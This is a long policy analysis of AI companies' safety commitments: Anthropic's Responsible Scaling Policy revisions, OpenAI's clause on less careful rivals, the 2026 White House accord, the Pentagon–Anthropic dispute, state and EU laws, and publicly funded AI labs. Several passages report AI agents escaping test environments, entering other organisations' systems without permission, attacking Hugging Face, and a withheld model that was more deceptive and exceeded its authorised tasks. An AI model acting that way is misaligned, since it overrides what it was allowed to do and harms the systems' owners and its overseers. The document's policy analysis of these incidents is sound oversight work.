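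A commitment similar to Anthropic's pause clause was now an international norm, at least on paper. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind released its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. Meta and xAI followed in 2025. Anthropic claims some credit for this, and the order of events supports that claim. But each company chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and decided for itself whether it had passed them. The Bermuda delegates had also relied on loose wording, but they met every year and could see how each centre interpreted it.

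### How Anthropic's policy worked before the rewrite

Anthropic built its first policy around AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. It defined levels 2 and 3 in detail. Levels 4 and above were for models several generations away, and it left them largely undefined.

Some of the early rules were precise enough for a company to tell when it had broken them. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses and two others posed minimal risk, then extended the interval between tests to six months. It said the shorter deadline had forced staff to test often rather than thoroughly. That is plausible, but the change also relaxed a rule the company had just broken.

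In May 2025 Anthropic put level 3 safeguards into use, including software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It says the policy pushed it to develop them. This is the best evidence that the policy changed what the company did, but Anthropic also found the cost reasonable, so keeping the promise had not yet required much sacrifice.

That same month, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic changed the standard just before applying it, and outsiders could not judge whether it did so because of its risk assessment or because the original standard was hard to meet.

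### The review of July 2026

By 2026 other companies were also loosening their promises. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made these pledges depend on what their competitors did.

The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a company survey. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Anthropic could rank first despite having weakened its main promise because the panel graded its whole safety record, including its research and its openness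 about testing.

These grades depend heavily on the panel's judgement. The experts chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also campaigns for slower AI development and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. The finding about pause pledges is more reliable than the grades because readers can compare the old and new policies.

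The review also found gaps in how companies had carried out the Seoul agreement. Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu AI, still had no published framework. The panel asked Mistral, a French signatory, to publish a full one. xAI had a framework, but the reviewers found that it had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, according to the Future of Life Institute. Between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed those bans and sought defence partnerships. Each company could have had reasons besides money, such as a belief that democracies should have the best technology. But the bans were clear and public, and they did not last once governments became important customers.

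### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic has provided the fullest record of a weakened promise, because it published both versions of the promise and explained the difference. The revised promise is in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever competitors do (with one exception added in October 2024) | Carry out the measures it can achieve alone, and recommend stricter ones for the whole industry |
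| Safeguards for future models | Levels with required controls, the higher ones still to be written | A strong argument that the risk is contained |
| If the safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only in certain situations, which depend on competitors |

The first policy was also conditional in one sense, since its duties depended on what a model could do. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. Version 3.0 of the policy went further and made even the duty to delay conditional.

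Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results had been too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety and were more interested in growth and competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that very capable models would need. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

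The last reason is the strongest, but it does not fully explain the change. Under the old policy, a company that could not provide the required safeguards would normally have had to pause. Anthropic was no longer willing to pause if its competitors kept going. It argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

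That could well happen, but the argument is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep selling new models. It depends on the assumptions that competitors would ignore a pause and that Anthropic would do more good by staying at the frontier than by showing that a company can stop. Neither assumption has really been tested, and Anthropic itself wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

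Anthropic announced and explained the change before it needed the extra freedom, whereas Celera quietly dropped its quarterly data releases after failing to make them. Openness is better for people relying on a promise, because they at least know it has gone. But because Anthropic changed the policy in advance, nobody will find out whether it would have kept to the original.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

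The current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, describes three situations involving competitors:

1. Anthropic is clearly ahead, with a "highly capable" model that no competitor will match soon. It will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
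2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case. It will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
3. A competitor has adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The promise is weakest in a close race. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to build highly capable models, and one competitor has poor safeguards. The first rule does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because it requires all the competitors to be careful. One careless company can therefore free Anthropic, and any other company that adopts the same terms, from any duty to delay.

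The duty to delay also covers only highly capable models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems likely to have doubled the pace of AI progress, with further acceleration to come. For less capable models, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing level 3 protections, whatever competitors do. The policy therefore still contains unconditional promises, but no general promise to stop.

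### What Anthropic added, and what the critics said

Version 3.0 partly makes up for the lost certainty by requiring Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated plans for its safety work. These plans are public goals rather than binding commitments, and the company grades its own progress. By April 2026 it had met two of the goals by launching research projects on much stronger security and completing an internal report on how data retention affects its safeguards.

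Anthropic's policy also requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify them. In certain cases, an outside reviewer must see the report with few or no redactions and comment on it publicly. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and should not get all their income from it and similar companies. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said none of its models required outside review yet, though it was running trials.

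About once a year, a third party will also check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. The auditor could find that the company published every report on time without judging whether it should have released the model.

These measures would address a serious weakness of the original policy by making it easier for outsiders to see what Anthropic is doing, but they would do less to make the company stop. Wang and colleagues had asked for promises that the public could verify. Anthropic moved in that direction, but it also gave up the promise that was most important to verify.

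The AI Safety Index's expert panel wanted Anthropic to reverse the change. The panel called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost" that had undermined safety frameworks generally. Stuart Russell, a panel member and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said companies were now planning to release systems even when this was "demonstrably unsafe". His claim goes further than Anthropic's policy, which commits the company to keeping certain protections and explaining its decisions. But he is right that the policy no longer rules out such a release in a close race.

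Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified that Anthropic may pause even when no rule requires it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the threshold for automated research and reduced the number of staff entitled to see full Risk Reports |

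The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and chooses some of its directors, so version 3.2 somewhat strengthened outside influence. Version 3.4 reduced the number of employees who see fully unredacted Risk Reports. Previously everyone with regular clearance received them. Now at least 200 employees do, and the others with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Staff are among the few people who could notice a broken promise, so this restriction makes broken promises harder to detect, even if the security reason is sound.

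The thresholds are harder to judge. In February, the biological weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In the current version, a model must be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The capability requirement is now harder to meet and the damage requirement easier. When the Bermuda group raised its threshold from 1,000 letters to 2,000, anyone could work out the effect.

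### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

In April 2025, about six months after Anthropic added its footnote, OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The company attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and it would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

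OpenAI's clause sets a requirement that the company may relax after a competitor acts. Anthropic's current policy imposes no duty to delay until the company has the right evidence about its competitors. OpenAI's version is therefore stronger on paper, and a public announcement would at least make the adjustment visible. But OpenAI decides whether all four conditions apply. If a dangerous system is already available, OpenAI can also argue that releasing another adds little risk, and the next company can make the same argument.

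The public genome project turned down a conditional rule in 1999, but AI companies have stronger reasons to want one because they have sales to lose. Reciprocity can also make cooperation easier if each company can see that the others are keeping their commitments. At present they mostly can't, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether its competitor rules apply.

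### Two companies that did hold back

In the autumn of 2026 both companies nevertheless held back models. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, who led safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

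This is real evidence that OpenAI's tests could stop a release. OpenAI gave up fairly little, though, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Withholding the model was also partly in the company's commercial interest. A business that lets software act on its behalf does not want it to deceive its staff or exceed its instructions, so OpenAI might have lost customers by releasing the model. A harder test would be a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

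But the same week, on 29 September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. It also reported that executives had pressed for faster testing. Duball described the hack as the trigger for the latest push for safety measures, so OpenAI may have been unusually cautious that autumn.

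On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

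Nothing in the announcement suggests that Anthropic's policy required the delay, so the company seems to have used the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in April. It did so while competitors were still training models, something it had declined to promise in February. Because it was willing to act alone here, the loss of the old clause looks less serious. But the company can resume whenever it chooses, and its staff and the public have no rule to hold it to.

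The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of the six-week training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its forecasters' median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length. Smaller experiments at Anthropic and work at other companies continue during the delay, which probably explains much of the difference.

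The estimate supports Anthropic's argument that one company can do little to slow the field. It does not measure whether six more weeks of work on security will make the next model safer, which was the delay's stated purpose. If a six-week delay hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive, it may not change Anthropic's place in the race much either, so the company could probably promise delays of that length in advance.

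### The White House accord and its first deadline

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia made the newest promises at a meeting with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, where they signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models had got out of test environments. In four cases, Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission.

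Each company agreed to set up four layers of control over its frontier models:

- Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else.

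Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The White House announced no means of enforcing it. As Mascellino describes them, the four layers do not oblige a company to publish an audit or to hold back a model until it has fixed the problems. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but agreed to follow them in any case.

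In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but noted that it left some questions open. Alex Pascal, director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

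The companies had no dates to meet until early December, when they agreed a timetable with Trump's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed these deadlines on 6 December:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a group of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
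| 31 December 2026 | Publish a roadmap, with dates, for building technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is complying |

This improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no deadlines and no auditors. On 1 January, outsiders can check whether a company has published a roadmap, and they can ask it to name its auditor. These steps are also cheap, because hiring an auditor costs very little compared with delaying a model, and several of the companies already had safety teams.

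The audits could matter much more, depending on what the auditors can see and whether they can report it publicly. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this with rules on reviewers' finances and their freedom to publish. The timetable sets no deadline for any auditor to finish.

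## Could funders, customers and lawmakers bind AI labs?

The auditors that AI companies promised to appoint under the September 2026 accord can report a problem but cannot make a company fix it. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust had the power to make the genome centres comply. They paid for most of the sequencing, and the centres had few other places to get the money. Anyone could see a breach, and both funders wanted the data released.

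Investors, government customers and lawmakers each have some power over AI companies, but none of them meets all four conditions.

### Investors and suppliers of computing power

A few large companies both invest in AI developers and rent them computing power. Microsoft does this for OpenAI, and Amazon and Google do it for Anthropic. A developer that lost such a backer would struggle to replace the computing power quickly, so these companies have some of the leverage the NIH had.

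The three cloud companies that back AI developers have less reason to use their influence for safety. A cloud company earns more when its customers train larger models, and all three also build their own. Their contracts with developers are largely private, so outsiders can't tell what safety terms the contracts contain or whether a developer has broken one.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, California's attorney general sought to protect safety decisions from investor pressure by getting the company to agree that directors would ignore shareholders' financial interests when making them. But the newsletter Obsolete reported that the restructuring also ended the caps on investors' profits, which gave investors more to gain from fast growth.

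Some of OpenAI's leaders also have a stake in its suppliers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the restructuring, the company signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months later. OpenAI's president, its chief executive Sam Altman and another director owned shares in Cerebras.

Selling shares to the public, as Anthropic is preparing to do, would spread ownership among people who can sell their shares but seldom negotiate terms. But if lawsuits over careless testing led to large penalties, shareholders would have a stronger financial reason to ask how a company tests its models.

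### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can refuse to buy from careless suppliers, as the United States has begun to do with synthetic DNA. But the US Department of Defense used its buying power with Anthropic to oppose a restriction.

The Department of War began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025 the department and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract. Anthropic later asked for assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

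In late February and early March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's written justification "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

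Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. They disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal court in San Francisco | Temporarily sided with Anthropic |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case |
| August | San Francisco | Found the designation before it unlawful |
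| 25 September | Washington | Upheld the other designation by two votes to one |

The government's argument was partly about trust. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). His majority opinion held that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

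Anthropic argued that the government was excluding it for disagreeing with the administration, and the San Francisco court agreed that the designation it reviewed was retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case. The company argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

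The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The department could have bought from another company. The ban on contractors went much further, because it threatened Anthropic's sales to businesses that did not object to its terms. Other developers can now see that if they refuse a powerful customer, they may lose more than the contract.

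The dispute is also one of the few cases in which an AI company kept a restriction while being penalized for it. Anthropic had already dropped a broader ban on military uses, but it went to court rather than give up the two remaining limits.

### What OpenAI agreed with California

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and it needed to restructure before it could sell shares to the public. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had to review the plan because they supervise charities. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The final plan kept the nonprofit in control, and neither state objected.

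California's terms are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed that October. These are the clauses that matter most for safety:

| Clause | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, directors of the for-profit company consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
| 9 | A safety committee of the nonprofit's board has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security |
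| 10 | The committee's chair is not a director of the for-profit company but can attend all its board meetings |
| 11 | The committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it, and the state gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority |
| 12 | OpenAI continues its measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others |
| 14 | Within a year, at least one more director serves only on the nonprofit's board |
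| 17, 18 | The company publishes a yearly report on its mission, and its leaders are available to meet the attorney general's office regularly |
| 19, 20 | The state gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or mission, and can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review it |
| 24 | A San Francisco court settles disputes |

OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without the state's written consent, so it is harder to drop than a voluntary policy. But clause 11 only gives the committee the power to stop a release and sets no conditions under which it must do so, so a committee that approved every model could still comply. The state can easily check who sits on which board, but it would struggle to prove that directors considered profit when they judged a model safe.

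The attorney general also had the most leverage before he signed, while he could still object to the restructuring, whereas the NIH could keep deciding whether to renew a centre's grant.

### One year later

OpenAI met the deadline in clause 14 with about six weeks to spare by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the nonprofit's board in September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the board's 11 members are also directors of the for-profit company.

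OpenAI could do much of what its critics object to without breaching the memorandum. The critics also complain that OpenAI removed references to safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years. They say the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff its safety committee properly, but no clause requires this. Clause 13 only obliges the for-profit company to provide services and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. The memorandum also defines the mission by the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing a mission statement elsewhere would not necessarily be a breach.

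On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face that July. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

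OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It said it took the problem seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The court has not yet ruled.

The state brought the case under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and did not need the memorandum for either claim. It argues in part that OpenAI misled people by promising secure test environments and close monitoring while breaking its own internal policies. If the state wins on that point, it will be able to enforce some safety assurances made in public as it would any other business's product claims. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June under a similar law, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported.

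A company can reduce its risk under laws against misleading the public by promising less. The nuisance claim avoids this drawback because it depends on the danger OpenAI created rather than on what the company said.

### Laws that turn a company's policy into a duty

Some newer laws require AI companies to write a safety framework and follow it. One is California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they will take when a model crosses a threshold. They must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

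New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and gives labs 72 hours to report an incident (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). New York cannot enforce it until it takes effect, which is due in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

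These laws come closest to making a voluntary promise work like a grant condition. But the company still writes the promise, so if its framework says it will delay a model only when competitors are equally careful, the state can enforce only that. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic replaced its pause clause in February 2026, and the law did not prevent the change.

California's law has also been hard to apply. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which could bring millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Fortune, 2026). In September another complaint, from the Midas Project, said OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Private groups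 can publicise a suspected breach, but only the attorney general can seek a fine.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). That may be why Bonta turned to older laws.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power by putting binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. A code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies by other means.

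Under the code, companies adopt a safety framework before they put a model on the market. The framework divides risk into tiers, including at least one for abilities that no current model has. Companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies. The maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that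 the EU AI Act exempts research, which might put internal testing outside the Commission's authority.

### Bills before Congress

Three major federal proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version would have required companies to let outside evaluators work inside them.
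- The MONITOR Act would make companies get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm their models unintentionally do to others.

All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act comes closest to the NIH's position, because a company could not release a model first and argue about its safety later. The government would still have to judge whether a model was dangerous, which is hard.

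### A standards body run by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body to test the most capable AI models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. By September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

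US law requires most stockbrokers to belong to a regulator, so they cannot simply leave when they dislike a ruling. An AI standards body without that legal backing would resemble the gene synthesis firms' consortium. It could agree on common tests and save each company the cost of designing its own, but a developer could ignore a bad result or refuse to join.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She wanted agreed measurements, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks and a duty to fix the problems. A standards body could provide the first two fairly easily. The duty to fix problems would probably need a law or a contract, because a company facing a costly delay would have the most reason to leave the standards body.

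### Objections to binding rules

Lawmakers may write rules before anyone understands the risks, and then find them difficult to change. SB 53, for example, missed a major incident within seven months of taking effect. Requiring companies to keep their own frameworks up to date avoids writing technical details into law, and the EU code's extra risk tier makes companies plan for abilities that models do not yet have. But a company can also use an update to weaken its framework. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting a few minimum duties, such as outside testing, and leaving the methods to regulators.

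Large companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California's legislature weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's proposals included independent audits and controls for shutting models down.

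Rules that are expensive to follow could also keep out smaller competitors. SB 53 limits that danger by applying its framework requirement only to large developers. Judging by the lobbying, big companies are at least as likely to seek weak rules as expensive ones. An industry-run standards body would be more prone to both problems, because the companies it tests would help design the tests.

Companies might also move somewhere with looser rules. California addressed this risk in the memorandum, under which OpenAI keeps its headquarters in the state and must give notice before moving them. This protects the state's jobs and tax revenue as well as its oversight.

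Moving does not help a company much if the rules depend on where it sells its models. A developer that leaves California for Texas still has to comply with the AI Act to sell in Europe, and giving up European customers would be expensive. China has also required many public AI services to register and pass a security assessment before launch since 2023, although Zhang and colleagues note that its rules mostly address content and security rather than catastrophic risks. The threat to leave is more credible for training and internal testing, which a company can move abroad while still selling to the same customers.

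## Could a publicly funded rival steady AI labs' commitments?

The Human Genome Project limited what Celera could do without authority over it. Because the public centres kept sequencing, the company could restrict the use of genes by contract for two years at most. Similarly, a government could fund a competitor to AI companies even if it can't agree on a law to regulate them.

But this kind of competition worked because the public side wanted to publish the data that Celera was selling, which undercut Celera's secrecy. With a dangerous AI model the aim is restraint, and a public lab that declines to release such a model does not stop a company from selling one and may even send it more customers. A public rival could only make companies more careful indirectly.

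### Proposals modelled on the genome project and CERN

Lilian Coral of the think tank New America argued in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration* (2024) that the genome project was a better guide to AI policy than nuclear weapons. She wanted governments, universities and companies to build an open, public language model for civic institutions. She also proposed that governments and industry hold a meeting like the one in Bermuda to agree on rules for releasing new models. In her full article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, she calls Celera's programme "complementary" to the public one, which leaves out most of the conflict between them. The Bermuda rules were about openness, so they offer little guidance on when to hold a model back.

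Other proposals are modeled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954 and still fund together. Some would create a new public lab alongside the companies. *CERN for AI*, a plan for Europe by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that the EU can't depend on foreign, profit-driven companies, or on regulation alone, to make AI trustworthy.

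In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) calls for publicly funded frontier AI for researchers. He points out that scientists now have to type unpublished ideas into companies' systems, and that the strongest models are available only to people the companies choose. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a model it had not released. Koukoulopoulos accepts that public AI "cannot prevent private companies from pursuing scientific results". His plan would give scientists an alternative, but it is not meant to slow the companies down.

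A merger of the leading projects could slow them down. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage argues for combining frontier AI efforts into a single secure and transparent project. Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a version in which one international facility would carry out all frontier training. A separate monitoring agency would let countries import large numbers of AI chips only if they agreed to safe practices it could verify. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes merging the projects in stages. The United States and its allies would start with a pilot project, expand it if it worked, absorb the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with their adversaries.

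If there were only one project, its developers couldn't use competition as an excuse for breaking their promises, but whoever ran it would have enormous power. The research organisation Forethought warns that the first project to build human-level AI could become a de facto world government, so it prefers a project run by a coalition of democracies to one run by a single country.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a new lab trying to catch up would do little for safety, while a merger combined with a pause would help but is unrealistic. It says that rival chief executives are unlikely ever to agree to this, and that even Mistral, which is well behind the leaders, would probably refuse to be absorbed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has sounded more willing. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if all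 the other big companies agreed to one. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), adding that he had always hoped for scientific collaboration at this stage. His answer depended on all the other companies agreeing first, which would be hard to achieve.

### What governments are paying for in 2026

The nearest thing to a public rival is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit lab devoted to open science, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched on 2 December 2026. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will do research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power than universities have. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

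The table compares EFAI with other public programmes. Koukoulopoulos gives the figures for Canada and the gigafactories. The other figures come from Bennet's *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (2026), The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*, OpenEuroLLM (2025) and the European Commission's *Commission launches Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. A GPU hour is one hour of computing on one of the chips used to train AI.

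| Programme | What it provides |
|---|---|
| EFAI | More than €1 billion to start, and a planned 100 million GPU hours a year for five years |
| EU gigafactories (up to seven large computing centres) | Up to €10 billion of public money, expected to attract at least €20 billion more |
| Canada's public computing strategy | C$2 billion over five years |
| US regional computing hubs (ten at first) | $100 million |
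| German contest to start new frontier labs | €125 million, with at most €26.5 million per team |
| OpenEuroLLM (open European language models) | Over 10 million GPU hours |
| EU Frontier AI Grand Challenge | For one winner, up to 2.5 percent of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year |

The US government also supports a National AI Research Resource, which gives scientists computing power. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that UC San Diego and UT Austin will jointly run the resource's new operations centre. Most of this spending, in both Europe and North America, is on computing power for other people's projects. A computing centre can help a university study AI safety, but it does not build a model that competes with Claude or GPT.

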